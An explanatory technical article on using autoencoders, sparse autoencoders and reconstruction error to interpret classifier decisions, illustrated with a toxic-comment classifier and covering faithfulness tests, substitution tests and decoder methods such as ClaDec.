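# Autoencoders and reconstruction error for interpreting classifier decisions

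## Classifiers, autoencoders and what counts as an explanation

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several labels. For example, it might label a photograph "handbag" or "sandal", or an online comment "toxic" or "non-toxic". Most classifiers of text and images are neural networks, which compute a label through millions of arithmetic operations that nobody can follow by reading them. An autoencoder is a neural network that turns data into a restricted code and then rebuilds the data from that code. The code cannot hold all the information in the data, so the rebuilt version differs from the original, and this difference is called the reconstruction error.

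Researchers attach autoencoders to classifiers to find out what a decision is based on. The autoencoder gives them something they can inspect, such as a reconstructed image or a short list of active features, instead of a long vector of numbers. This output may not describe the classifier accurately, and checking whether it does is harder than producing it.

### From a comment to a label

The running example is a classifier that separates toxic online comments from non-toxic ones. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built it by further training RoBERTa-base, a language model already trained on a large body of general text. Their data came from Civil Comments, a public collection of over 1.8 million comments from news websites (*Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, 2023). Each comment has a toxicity score, and Dhara and Sheth counted scores of 0.5 or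 more as toxic. They used 20,000 comments for training and 4,000 for the final test.

Such a classifier first splits a comment into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer updates every token's vector using the other tokens' vectors, so the vector for "sick" can differ between "sick joke" and "sick child". The vector a layer produces for a token is called an activation, and in models of this size it has 768 numbers.

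RoBERTa also adds a special token that stands for the text as a whole. Dhara and Sheth put a linear layer on top of the final activation h of this token. For each label the layer computes a weighted sum, and the result is the label's logit, its raw score:

z_toxic = w_toxic · h + b_toxic

A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into a probability. With two labels it reduces to

p(toxic) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_toxic − z_non-toxic))

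Only the difference between the logits matters. If they are 1.2 and −0.8, the difference is 2 and the probability of "toxic" is 0.88. A threshold then turns the probability into a label. At a threshold of 0.5 the comment counts as toxic whenever the toxic logit is the larger one; a platform that worries about deleting harmless comments could demand 0.9 instead. (This threshold is distinct from the 0.5 that Dhara and Sheth applied to the dataset's scores, which fixed the correct answers before any training took place.)

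An explanation can therefore address the label, the probability or the logit, and the choice affects how important a word appears. Suppose that deleting a word lowers the logit difference from 6 to 4. The label stays the same and the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982, but the evidence for "toxic" shrinks by a third on the logit scale.

### Why the label alone is not enough

The classifier labelled 3,762 of the 4,000 test comments correctly, an accuracy of 94%. Only 316 of the comments were toxic, so labelling every comment non-toxic would have given an accuracy of 92%. The classifier caught 196 of the toxic comments, missed 120, and flagged 118 harmless ones. Its F1 score on the toxic class, which combines the share of toxic comments caught with the share of flags that were right, was 0.62.

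The classifier missed 38% of the toxic comments and flagged 3% of the harmless ones. Dhara and Sheth conclude that it leans neither towards over-flagging nor towards under-detection because they compare the error counts, which are nearly equal (118 and 120), rather than the error rates.

To explain the mistakes, they used two attribution methods, which score each token's contribution to the prediction. Shapley Additive Explanations uses a rule from game theory for dividing a result among contributors. Integrated Gradients adds up the prediction's sensitivity to each token along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual text. Wrongly flagged comments tended to be political or emotional, with the attribution concentrated on a single word. One was a sarcastic remark about "Lady" Hillary looking down on the "deplorable masses". Missed comments expressed hostility indirectly or rhetorically,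 and their attributions were weak and spread out.

A moderation team would want to know this, since a classifier that reacts to trigger words needs a different fix from one that cannot recognise an insinuation. But the evidence is thin, because Dhara and Sheth interpreted selected cases by eye and did not measure whether the attributions matched the classifier's behaviour, a limitation they acknowledge. Some of the attributions are also hard to interpret. For one comment that the classifier called non-toxic with probability 0.997, the three highest-scoring tokens under Integrated Gradients were "away", "war" and "to". Those tokens may have driven the decision, but a reader cannot tell from the list. Even a correct score for a word would not show what the network computed from it.

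Correct labels can need explaining too, because a classifier may reach them for bad reasons. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether hate-speech classifiers relied on words that name a race, gender or religion. They swapped one group's words for another's and measured how much the predicted probability changed. Then they ran 16 variants of attribution methods and checked whether high scores on identity words went with large changes in probability. With BERT (a close relative of RoBERTa) classifiers, the best variants used occlusion, which blanks out a token and recomputes the prediction. Variants that averaged scores over the numbers in a token's vector did considerably worse. An auditor who picked the wrong method could therefore clear a biased classifier. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which researchers deliberately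 trained models so that explanations would assign little importance to sensitive words while the bias remained.

### The autoencoder and its bottleneck

An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder turns an input x, a list of D numbers, into a code z. The decoder turns the code into a reconstruction x̂. In the notation of Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*:

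z = encoder(x)

x̂ = decoder(z)

L = ‖x̂ − x‖²

The loss L is the squared distance between the input x and its reconstruction. Training adjusts both networks to make L small over many examples, and needs no labels. The input can be the pixels of an image, the vectors of a comment's tokens, or an activation from inside another network.

An unrestricted autoencoder could reach zero loss by copying its input, and its code would then be no easier to interpret than the input. The bottleneck prevents this copying.

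The older kind is a narrow code. The code has M numbers, with M much smaller than D, and training minimises the same quantity as before:

L = ‖decoder(encoder(x)) − x‖², where z has M ≪ D numbers

Training makes the network use its few numbers to encode whatever reduces the squared error most. If the encoder and decoder are both linear, the best solution amounts to principal component analysis, a statistical method that keeps the M directions along which the data vary most. This loss does not depend on a classifier. The label can depend on a small detail and not at all on a feature that varies a great deal, which is one reason to be careful about using reconstruction error as evidence about a decision.

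A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the opposite route. Its code is usually wider than the input, but only a few of the code's numbers may differ from zero for any one input. Peng and colleagues give the intuition: a whole dataset may span a great many concepts, while a single sentence or image contains very few of them. One way to get sparsity is to add a penalty to the loss:

L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

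Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the code, and a larger λ pushes more of them to zero. The other common way is to fix the number of active units in advance:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

L = ‖x̂ − x‖²

The W's are matrices and the b's are vectors, all learned in training. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU then sets any remaining negative values to zero. The loss needs no penalty term because TopK limits the number of nonzero values to at most K.

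Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE of this second type on a news-topic classifier. The SAE had 6,144 units for activations of 768 numbers, and K was 8. The decoder therefore rebuilt each token's activation from one constant vector plus at most eight others, each multiplied by a single number. Most of the appeal is that eight items are few enough for a person to go through one by one.

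Each unit of the code is a latent feature. Peng and colleagues distinguish a feature, which is a number, from a concept, which is a quality a person can describe in words, such as "mentions a protest". A feature is interpretable if its value rises and falls with one concept. Sparse training often yields such features, but the loss measures only reconstruction and sparsity, so researchers still need to check each feature's meaning against the texts that activate it. Some recent systems use a different bottleneck, in which the code is a passage of ordinary words.

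### Three places to attach it

Researchers can put an autoencoder in front of a classifier, so that the classifier receives reconstructions instead of the original inputs. Palacio, Folz and colleagues (2018) did this with image classifiers in *What do Deep Networks Like to See?* They trained an autoencoder to rebuild photographs, froze the classifier, and then trained the autoencoder's decoder further on the classifier's errors, so the decoder learned to preserve whatever helped the classifier predict the right label. Researchers can test whether a reconstruction keeps enough information for the classifier by substituting it for the original and measuring how the prediction changes. Even if the prediction holds, the classifier may have used information in the original that the reconstruction lacks. If a comment contains two insults and the reconstruction keeps one, the label may stay the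 same even though both insults had raised the logit.

A decoder can also show what one of the classifier's own layers has kept from the input. In *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, Schneider and Vlachos (2020) used the frozen classifier, up to a chosen layer, as the encoder and trained only a decoder to rebuild the input from that layer's activations. For the comment classifier, this could show whether the last layer still carries a comment's topic or only its tone. However, a detail may be missing from the reconstruction either because the classifier discarded it or because the decoder is unable to reproduce it. Schneider and Vlachos therefore trained a reference autoencoder of the same architecture purely to reconstruct, and attributed a missing detail to the classifier only if the reference preserved it. Even when the method finds information in a layer, later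 layers may ignore it.

The remaining option is to train the autoencoder on a layer's activations rather than the input, so that x is the activation and x̂ its reconstruction. Sparse autoencoders are usually used this way. Researchers can use them to find which recurring components make up an activation and which of these accompany a given label. Kerrigan and colleagues, for example, found a feature that became active on sports statistics, mostly in articles that the classifier correctly labelled "Sports". This is evidence of a correlation between the feature and the label. To show that the classifier depends on the feature, a researcher has to remove it from the activation and recompute the prediction, a step called ablation.

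This last arrangement is also the most convenient for comments. Palacio and colleagues and Schneider and Vlachos worked with images, whose reconstructions anyone can compare with the originals by eye. A comment is a string of discrete tokens, so a decoder that rebuilds it has to produce words or word vectors. Activations are ordinary vectors whether the input is an image or a comment.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

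The rest of this section relies on the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it.

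The two differed measurably in a hate-speech classifier. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab and asked annotators to highlight the words that justified a label of hateful or offensive. They then trained a recurrent network, which processes a text token by token, to bring its attention weights (the weights it uses to combine the tokens) closer to the human highlights. They took two sets of explanations from this one classifier, one from the attention weights and one from LIME, a method that alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses.

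They measured plausibility by agreement with the highlights, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Attention scored 0.841 and LIME 0.685. For faithfulness they took the five highest-ranked tokens r of a post x and computed two differences in the probability p of the predicted label:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

If the classifier relied on those tokens, removing them should lower the probability a lot (comprehensiveness), and keeping only them should lower it very little (sufficiency). LIME did better than attention on both measures, scoring 0.343 against 0.281 on comprehensiveness and −0.075 against 0.039 on sufficiency, where lower is better. The attention explanations looked more like human reasoning, as Mathew and colleagues had trained them to, but they were a poorer guide to the classifier.

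The gap in comprehensiveness is moderate. Jacovi and Goldberg also note that deletion tests like this one assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other, which neural networks do not guarantee. The two measures can also disagree. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training BERT on the same dataset. Training attention directly on the majority's highlights gave better agreement with humans than a scheme based on predicting masked highlights (0.651 against 0.504 on token overlap), but it scored worse on comprehensiveness and better on sufficiency. The human standard is not firm either, since agreement between annotators on which words to highlight was only 0.49, where 1 would be perfect.

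Prose explanations make this problem worse, since language models can easily write fluent text. *Explain the Flag* (2026) reports that explanations of wrongly classified texts scored lower for content but were still acceptably fluent, and that they tended to add details to justify the wrong label. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) adds utility, meaning whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal. But a useful explanation can also be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system even though all its highlights would be false.

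They conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, so they ask researchers to report how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. For an autoencoder, this means that a sharp reconstruction or a feature with an obvious name is evidence only of plausibility. To test faithfulness, a researcher has to substitute the reconstruction or remove the feature and measure whether the classifier's logit changes.

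## What reconstruction error says about a decision

An autoencoder may rebuild a comment badly because the comment is unlike those in the training data, or because the code is too small to hold what an ordinary comment contains. Reconstruction error measures how much information the code loses and gives a rough sign of how unusual the comment is. It does not measure how much that loss matters to the classifier, which may or may not label the rebuilt comment differently.

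### A low error that destroys the decision

Suppose a classifier receives two numbers for each comment, its length x₁ and its hostility x₂, both measured as deviations from the average. The two are independent, with variances of 9 and 1. The classifier ignores length and labels a comment toxic whenever x₂ is positive.

Now compress the two numbers into one with a linear autoencoder, which can keep only a single direction in the plane of length and hostility. If that direction makes an angle θ with the length axis, it retains a variance of 9cos²θ + sin²θ out of a total of 10. The expected error is therefore

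E = 10 − (9cos²θ + sin²θ) = 1 + 8sin²θ

The error is smallest, at 1, when θ = 0. The code is then the comment's length, and the autoencoder explains 90% of the variance. But every reconstruction has a hostility of 0, so the classifier gives all the reconstructions the same label. At θ = 90° the code is the hostility, the error is 9, and the autoencoder explains only 10% of the variance, but the classifier labels each reconstruction as it labels the original comment.

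Training to minimise the error will always choose length here, because a linear autoencoder amounts to principal component analysis.

*A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial data with two hidden factors. The first adds variance along one direction, so a linear autoencoder finds it easily. The second adds no variance. In the main example, the second factor is positive when the first is far from zero in either direction and negative otherwise, so the two are dependent but uncorrelated. Conde Mendes and colleagues defined labels by the direction of the second factor. The linear autoencoder had the lowest reconstruction error on new data, but classification from its code was no better than chance. An autoencoder with a ReLU unit had a higher error but classified much better.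 With enough training data, it also classified better than an autoencoder with a smoother unit (ELU), even though the ELU autoencoder had a lower error.

This result comes from one-unit autoencoders on invented data, so it does not show how often real data behave this way. It does show that reconstruction error alone is not enough to choose between two autoencoders when the goal is to preserve a label. One remedy is to use the classifier's errors in training the autoencoder, as Palacio and colleagues did with photographs.

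### Explaining why an input has a high error

In the two-number example, if the code holds the length, the error on a single comment is x₂². A comment of average length with a hostility of 3 has an error of 9. A comment with a length of 9 and a hostility of 0.1 has an error of 0.01. Each comment is three standard deviations from the average on one of the two numbers, but only the hostile one has a large error, because the code stores length and an unusual length therefore adds no error.

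Even so, high error is a common way to find unusual inputs. An autoencoder trained on normal records usually rebuilds normal records well and abnormal ones badly. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports a similar pattern for activations, where inputs unlike the training data often have a larger SAE error and need more active features. A moderation team could use the error as a warning that an SAE's explanation of a particular comment may be unreliable. Some methods also use reconstruction error to check that an altered input still resembles real data.

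A high error may itself need explaining. Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, developed a method for this and illustrated it with an imagined prescription database. One record shows a large amount of painkillers for a 30-year-old man with no other illnesses who was recently in a car accident. The autoencoder rebuilds the record X as X′, and the record's anomaly score adds up the errors of its n features:

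L(X, X′) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The method first ranks the features by reconstruction error and keeps the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total error. Antwarg and colleagues set this share at 80% by trial and error. In the example, the features with the largest errors are the drug amount, the number of days between prescription and purchase, and the doctor's name.

This list shows which features the autoencoder rebuilt badly, but not why. To explain each one, the method treats the autoencoder as a function whose only output is that feature's rebuilt value, x′ᵢ. It then applies Kernel SHAP, a version of Shapley Additive Explanations that needs only a model's inputs and outputs. Kernel SHAP scores each of the other features by how far it moved x′ᵢ from a baseline computed from a set of background records.

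The last step sorts the features into those that contribute to the anomaly and those that offset it. The true drug amount is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the autoencoder's output is 0.01. Features with negative scores pushed the output down, further from the true value: the five days since the last prescription, the man's age and his clean medical history. Antwarg and colleagues say that these contribute to the anomaly. The car accident pushed the output up, so it offsets the anomaly. When the output is above the true value, features with positive scores contribute and those with negative scores offset. An expert can see that the amount is odd for a healthy young man who was prescribed painkillers five days ago, and that the accident may justify it.

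Antwarg and colleagues tested the method on autoencoders they built by hand for data in which one feature was the sum of two others. They broke this relation in 5,000 records, and the method identified exactly the right features in all but seven. It identified them in those seven too after the researchers enlarged the background set. This is good evidence that the explanations are faithful, because the researchers knew what the autoencoders computed. They also gave experts at a car manufacturer explanations of 114 suspicious warranty claims. The four experts they interviewed said the explanations showed them where to look, which is evidence only that the explanations are useful.

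Kobayashi, Khasanova and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders* that the raw error of each feature can be misleading. On a photograph of a damaged hazelnut, the pixel errors highlighted the damage but also the nut's outline and some background noise. Their method passes the total error backwards through the autoencoder, layer by layer, and divides it among the inputs. For the hazelnut, the result was more concentrated on the damage.

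Both methods explain the autoencoder's output. If a company flags every record whose error exceeds a threshold, the autoencoder is the classifier, so explaining its error also explains the decision. But this doesn't explain the decisions of a separate toxicity classifier. For example, a polite comment full of Latin legal terms might have a high error, and Antwarg and colleagues' method could correctly trace the error to those terms while the classifier labelled the comment non-toxic with near certainty. Conversely, a stock insult that occurs thousands of times in the training data might have a very low error and a very high toxic logit.

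### The direction of the error

The classifier comes into the calculation once the autoencoder rebuilds one of its activations. Take the final activation h of the toxicity classifier, and let w be the difference between the weight vectors of the two labels, w_toxic − w_non-toxic. The difference between the logits is then z = w·h + b. If the reconstruction is ĥ and the error vector is e = h − ĥ, the classifier computes

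ẑ = w·ĥ + b = z − w·e

The reconstruction therefore changes the logit difference by −w·e, which equals −‖w‖‖e‖cos φ, where φ is the angle between w and e. Reconstruction error measures only ‖e‖², which does not depend on w or φ.

Suppose the activation has length 10, w has length 1 and the logit difference is 2, so the probability of "toxic" is 0.88. An error vector of length 2.5 accounts for 6.25 of the activation's squared length of 100, so the autoencoder explains about 94% of it. If the error points along w, the logit difference falls by 2.5 to −0.5, the probability drops to 0.38 and the label flips. If it points the opposite way, the logit difference rises to 4.5 and the probability to 0.99. If it is at right angles to w, the logit difference and the probability stay the same.

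An autoencoder's errors are not random, and nothing in its training prevents them from aligning with the direction w, so they could change the classifier's output more than random errors of the same length would. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between w and a random direction is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036. A random error of length 2.5 would therefore shift the logit difference by about 0.09 and the probability by about one percentage point.

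### The substitution test

At an earlier layer there is no single vector w, because the layers above transform the activation in nonlinear ways. The simplest solution is to run them. Let g be the part of the classifier that comes after the chosen layer, so that g(h) is the logit difference for the original activation. The substitution test computes

Δ = g(ĥ) − g(h)

for many inputs. At the final layer Δ is just −w·e. If the autoencoder rebuilds the input instead of an activation, g is the whole classifier.

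A useful report gives the average absolute value of Δ and the share of labels that flip. The signed average is a poor summary because a rise of 3 on one comment cancels a fall of 3 on another. A large Δ can also come from distortions introduced by the decoder, which a reference autoencoder helps to detect.

*Mind the Tail* (2026) applies the test to image classification. Its SAEs rebuild the activations for small patches of an image. The original and rebuilt activations then pass through the same frozen layers to the same linear probe, which assigns one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The probe is not retrained on the rebuilt activations, so it cannot learn to compensate for their errors.

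Most substitution tests of SAEs use language models, which predict the next token of a text. This is also classification, with tens of thousands of labels. The usual measure is the cross-entropy (CE), the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. *SharedSAE* (2026) reports the share of it that the reconstruction recovers:

recovered = (CE_ablated − CE_substituted) / (CE_ablated − CE_original)

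CE_ablated is the loss after replacing every activation with the average activation. The score is 1 if using the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and 0 if it raises the loss as much as using the average does.

This measure can make a poor reconstruction look good when ablation does a lot of damage. Suppose the loss is 2 originally, 3 after substitution and 12 after ablation. The recovered share is 90%, because substitution raises the loss by 1 and ablation raises it by 10. Yet a rise of 1 means that the probability of the correct token has typically fallen to about 37% of its original value.

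The loss also measures how well the model predicts the correct answer, but we want to know whether the model behaves as it did with the original activations. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports reconstructions with a loss 0.20 lower than that of the original activations, which gives a recovered share above 1. This improvement may be useful for engineering, but it still changes the predictions we want to explain. For example, an SAE whose reconstructions caught some of the toxic comments that a classifier misses would raise the accuracy while misrepresenting the classifier. SharedSAE also reports the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the model gives every token the same probability as before. It suits this purpose better because it compares the model's predictions with its original predictions instead of the correct answers.

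### What sparse autoencoders leave out

In March 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors change a language model's predictions more than random errors do. The test used about 2 million tokens and activations from GPT-2 small's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and updates. Gurnee replaced the activations with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the originals, then measured the change in predictions with the KL divergence. The SAE reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer.

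Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, traced much of the gap to how Gurnee chose the random points, rather than to SAEs losing precisely what the model needed. Gurnee's points were spread equally in all directions, whereas real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Lee and Heimersheim instead generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference between two of them as the random direction. They confirmed Gurnee's result with the original baseline, but most of the gap disappeared with the new one. The results varied considerably between layers.

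So SAE errors in GPT-2 seem to do about as much damage as other changes of the same size along directions in which activations really vary. This makes the errors less mysterious, but their size is still a poor guide to their effect. Lee and Heimersheim also tested "end-to-end" SAEs, which other researchers had trained to preserve the model's output probabilities as well as to be sparse. These SAEs generally have a large reconstruction error but a low KL divergence, which makes them a real counterpart of the code that keeps hostility and discards length.

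Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error vector x − Sae(x), where Sae(x) is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation x. If SAE errors were noise, nothing about them would be predictable from the activation. For each of three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B), the researchers took about 247,000 activations, fitted linear regressions on 150,000 and tested the regressions on the rest.

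One regression predicted the squared length of the error and explained between 70% and 95% of its variance across the SAEs tested. Another predicted the whole error vector and explained between 15% and 72%. The errors were therefore systematic. The tokens that a small SAE reconstructed badly were also mostly the ones that a larger SAE reconstructed badly.

The second regression splits the error into a linear part, which it can predict, and a nonlinear remainder. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, the remainder stayed about the same size as the SAEs grew wider with the number of active features held constant. They then trained new SAEs on each part. The SAE for the remainder left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. They infer that the remainder contains fewer features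 that a bigger SAE could still learn. Putting either part back into the reconstruction restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size.

For a classifier, predictable error is in one way worse than noise, because averaging over many comments does not remove the bias it causes. If part of the error is a linear function of the activation, e = Bh for some matrix B, that part changes the logit difference by −w·Bh, which is similar for similar comments. An SAE could therefore lower the toxic logit on sarcastic comments as a group. The simplest case is shrinkage. If every reconstruction were the original activation made 10% shorter, w·h would also shrink by 10%. Engels and colleagues did find reconstructions about 10% shorter than the originals, but shrinkage accounted for only some of the linear error.

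Later work suggests that an SAE's training data explain part of its reconstruction error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained only on clinical text with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on general text for the same family of models. On clinical text, the specialised SAEs had a smaller error with less linear structure. Presumably the general SAEs used more of their features for other subjects. An SAE trained on online comments might have the same advantage for a toxicity classifier, but this would need testing.

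*what is the functional role of sae errors*, another follow-up published online, examined how SAE errors affect the circuit in Gemma 2 2B that makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause. Removing the errors destroyed the circuit's performance, and restoring a small group of features in later layers brought it back. The errors therefore carried something essential to the task, which a few ordinary features carried in later layers. The study proposes that errors hold half-finished features that the model spreads over several layers, but its attempt to confirm this with a different kind of autoencoder stalled.

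The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that researchers use "dark matter" for several different quantities. It also notes that reconstruction error can include both structure that does not suit a sparse code and errors from poor fitting, so the total error does not show how much of it better training could recover.

### When explained variance is a fair substitute

Computing the reconstruction error takes less work than substitution, and there is evidence that the error can serve as a stand-in. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) ranked SAEs by mean squared error, recovered cross-entropy and KL divergence, and the rankings were almost identical, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. This is plausible where the SAEs are of similar kinds, because if their errors point in a similar mix of directions, the SAE with larger errors will degrade the model's output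 more.

The agreement may not hold when SAEs are trained differently. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs for several layers of a language model, trained on what remains of each activation after subtracting a linearly predictable component. These SAEs explained less of the variance in the original activations than ordinary SAEs, but recovered more of the cross-entropy when reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers at once.

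Reconstruction error is also a weaker guide for individual inputs. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) pooled 1,800 prompts for each of three behaviours over six SAEs on Gemma 3 1B. Unexplained variance had correlations of between −0.11 and 0.03 with two kinds of error in predicting the model's behaviour from combinations of features. A moderator deciding whether to trust the explanation of one comment would learn almost nothing from that comment's reconstruction error.

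The percentage of variance explained has a further defect, which Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured in ten language models. Such models produce extremely large values in a few dimensions at certain tokens. As a result, a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. If s is that direction's share, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) splits into two terms:

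FVU_total = s · FVU_dominant + (1 − s) · FVU_rest

The SAEs rebuilt the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is nearly zero and the factor 1 − s makes the second small. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where s is about 0.999, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained. Earlier work that Delisle and Tan cite found that these huge values are mostly independent of the input. An SAE can therefore get an excellent score largely by rebuilding values that hardly differ from one text to the next.

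One proposed fix is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. For Qwen, this cut the error in the other directions by 33.9%. In the models with the strongest dominance, substituting the new reconstructions did up to 44% less damage to the predictions. Leaving out the first token of each text also helps in some models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen the share was still 99.7%.

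All these comparisons use next-token prediction, and explained variance is probably a worse guide for a toxicity classifier. A language model scores tens of thousands of tokens, each with its own weight vector, so an error in almost any direction of the final activation will change some of the logits. In a classifier with two labels, the label depends only on the final activation's component along w, so the other 767 dimensions can account for nearly all of the explained variance without affecting the label.

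A low reconstruction error does not show that a sparse autoencoder has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data built from 3,200 known features.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares four kinds of SAE. In its simplest setting, three of them explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 true features (BatchTopK found 3), while the fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic setting, where some features were much more common than others, all four explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others between 7% and 9%. Similarly, when a code is made of words, a passage can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still describe it wrongly.

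## Decoding what a classifier's layer has kept

A decoder trained on the activations of one layer of a frozen classifier turns them back into an image that can be compared with the original. If the decoder reconstructs a striped shirt as plain, the classifier may have discarded the stripes by that layer, but the reconstruction alone cannot show that the stripes played no part in the decision.

### Inverting a layer

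Researchers call this kind of rebuilding feature inversion. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, did it without a decoder. They computed the activation Φ₀ of a photograph, started again from random noise, and adjusted the pixels until the noise produced nearly the same activation. The adjustment minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

where Φ(x) is the activation of the candidate image x, and R(x) penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. From the 1,000 numbers in the last layer of a network much like AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, they obtained five different images with practically the same activation. Some reconstructions of a flamingo contained several flamingos, at different positions and sizes. When Mahendran and Vedaldi gave R much less weight, the activations still matched closely but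 the images barely resembled anything natural. The penalty therefore does much of the work of making the result look like a photograph.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a decoder f instead. They showed it many photographs x with their activations φ and minimised the expected squared error E‖x − f(φ)‖². The function that minimises this is an average:

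f(φ₀) = E[x | φ = φ₀]

An ideal decoder outputs the mean of all natural images that could have produced the activation φ₀, weighted by how likely each one is. The output is sharp where these images match and blurred where they differ, so blur indicates details that the layer does not determine. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) treats this averaging as a defect because it over-smooths the images. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) instead inverts the representation with a density model, which assigns probabilities to possible inputs rather than averaging them.

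A decoder can also rebuild the classifier's later activations instead of the image. *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) attaches an autoencoder-like "explainer" to a middle layer of a frozen image classifier. The explainer's encoder produces maps that should each respond to a single part of an animal, such as a bird's head, and its decoder rebuilds the activations of two later layers. A side channel carries textures that the part maps cannot represent, and the training loss penalizes reliance on this channel.

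Zhang and colleagues then replaced each classifier's original activations with the rebuilt ones. With six kinds of animal to classify, the error rate rose from 6.12% to 6.62% for one network, from 5.95% to 6.97% for another, and from 2.03% to 2.17% for the largest. The explainer had kept most of what the later layers needed. Because these error rates are measured against the correct labels, they do not show how often the substitution changed a classifier's prediction.

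### ClaDec and its reference autoencoder

ClaDec, short for classifier-decoder, is Schneider and Vlachos's method of decoding a frozen classifier's layers. They extended it and tested it on more data in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022).

The researcher computes the activation L(X) of a chosen layer L for every image X in a dataset similar to the classifier's training data, then trains a decoder D to reconstruct X from L(X). Training minimises the squared pixel error between X and the reconstruction X̂_E = D(L(X)), so it needs no labels.

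The reference autoencoder, whose encoder is trained together with its decoder, produces a second reconstruction, X̂_R. The explanation of a decision consists of three pictures: the original X, the classifier's reconstruction X̂_E and the reference reconstruction X̂_R.

ClaDec's rule is to attribute a difference between X and X̂_E to the classifier only if X̂_R does not differ from X in the same way, since otherwise the decoder may have caused it. On pictures of handbags, neither decoder reproduced detailed textures, so the missing textures were not evidence about the classifier. The reference reproduced the bags' grey tones but ClaDec did not, and Schneider and Vlachos conclude that the classifier does not rely on precise grey tones to recognise a handbag.

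Comparing reconstructions from different layers can show where a mistake develops. For a sandal that the classifier mislabelled, the reconstruction from the third-last layer already looked like a sneaker, with the gaps between the straps filled in, while the reference still showed a sandal. When the classifier mistook a handwritten 9 for a 7, the loop of the 9 opened gradually from layer to layer.

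Before ClaDec, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained reference autoencoders with the same architecture as their inversion networks. They used the difference in reconstruction error to estimate how much information AlexNet loses by being trained for classification. With ClaDec, Schneider and Vlachos made this comparison part of every explanation.

The gap may also arise because training can adapt the reference encoder's code to the decoder, while the classifier stays frozen. The classifier's activation may therefore contain a detail in a form that this decoder fails to decode. A bigger decoder or a longer training run might recover it.

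### Adding the classifier's loss

Plain reconstructions seemed to Schneider and Vlachos to reflect the images more than the classifier. They therefore added a second term to the decoder's loss:

Loss = (1 − α) · Σᵢ (Xᵢ − X̂_E,ᵢ)² + α · Loss(C(X̂_E), Y)

Here C is the frozen classifier, Y is the correct label, and α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the decoder only reconstructs. As α rises, training puts more weight on producing images that the classifier labels correctly.

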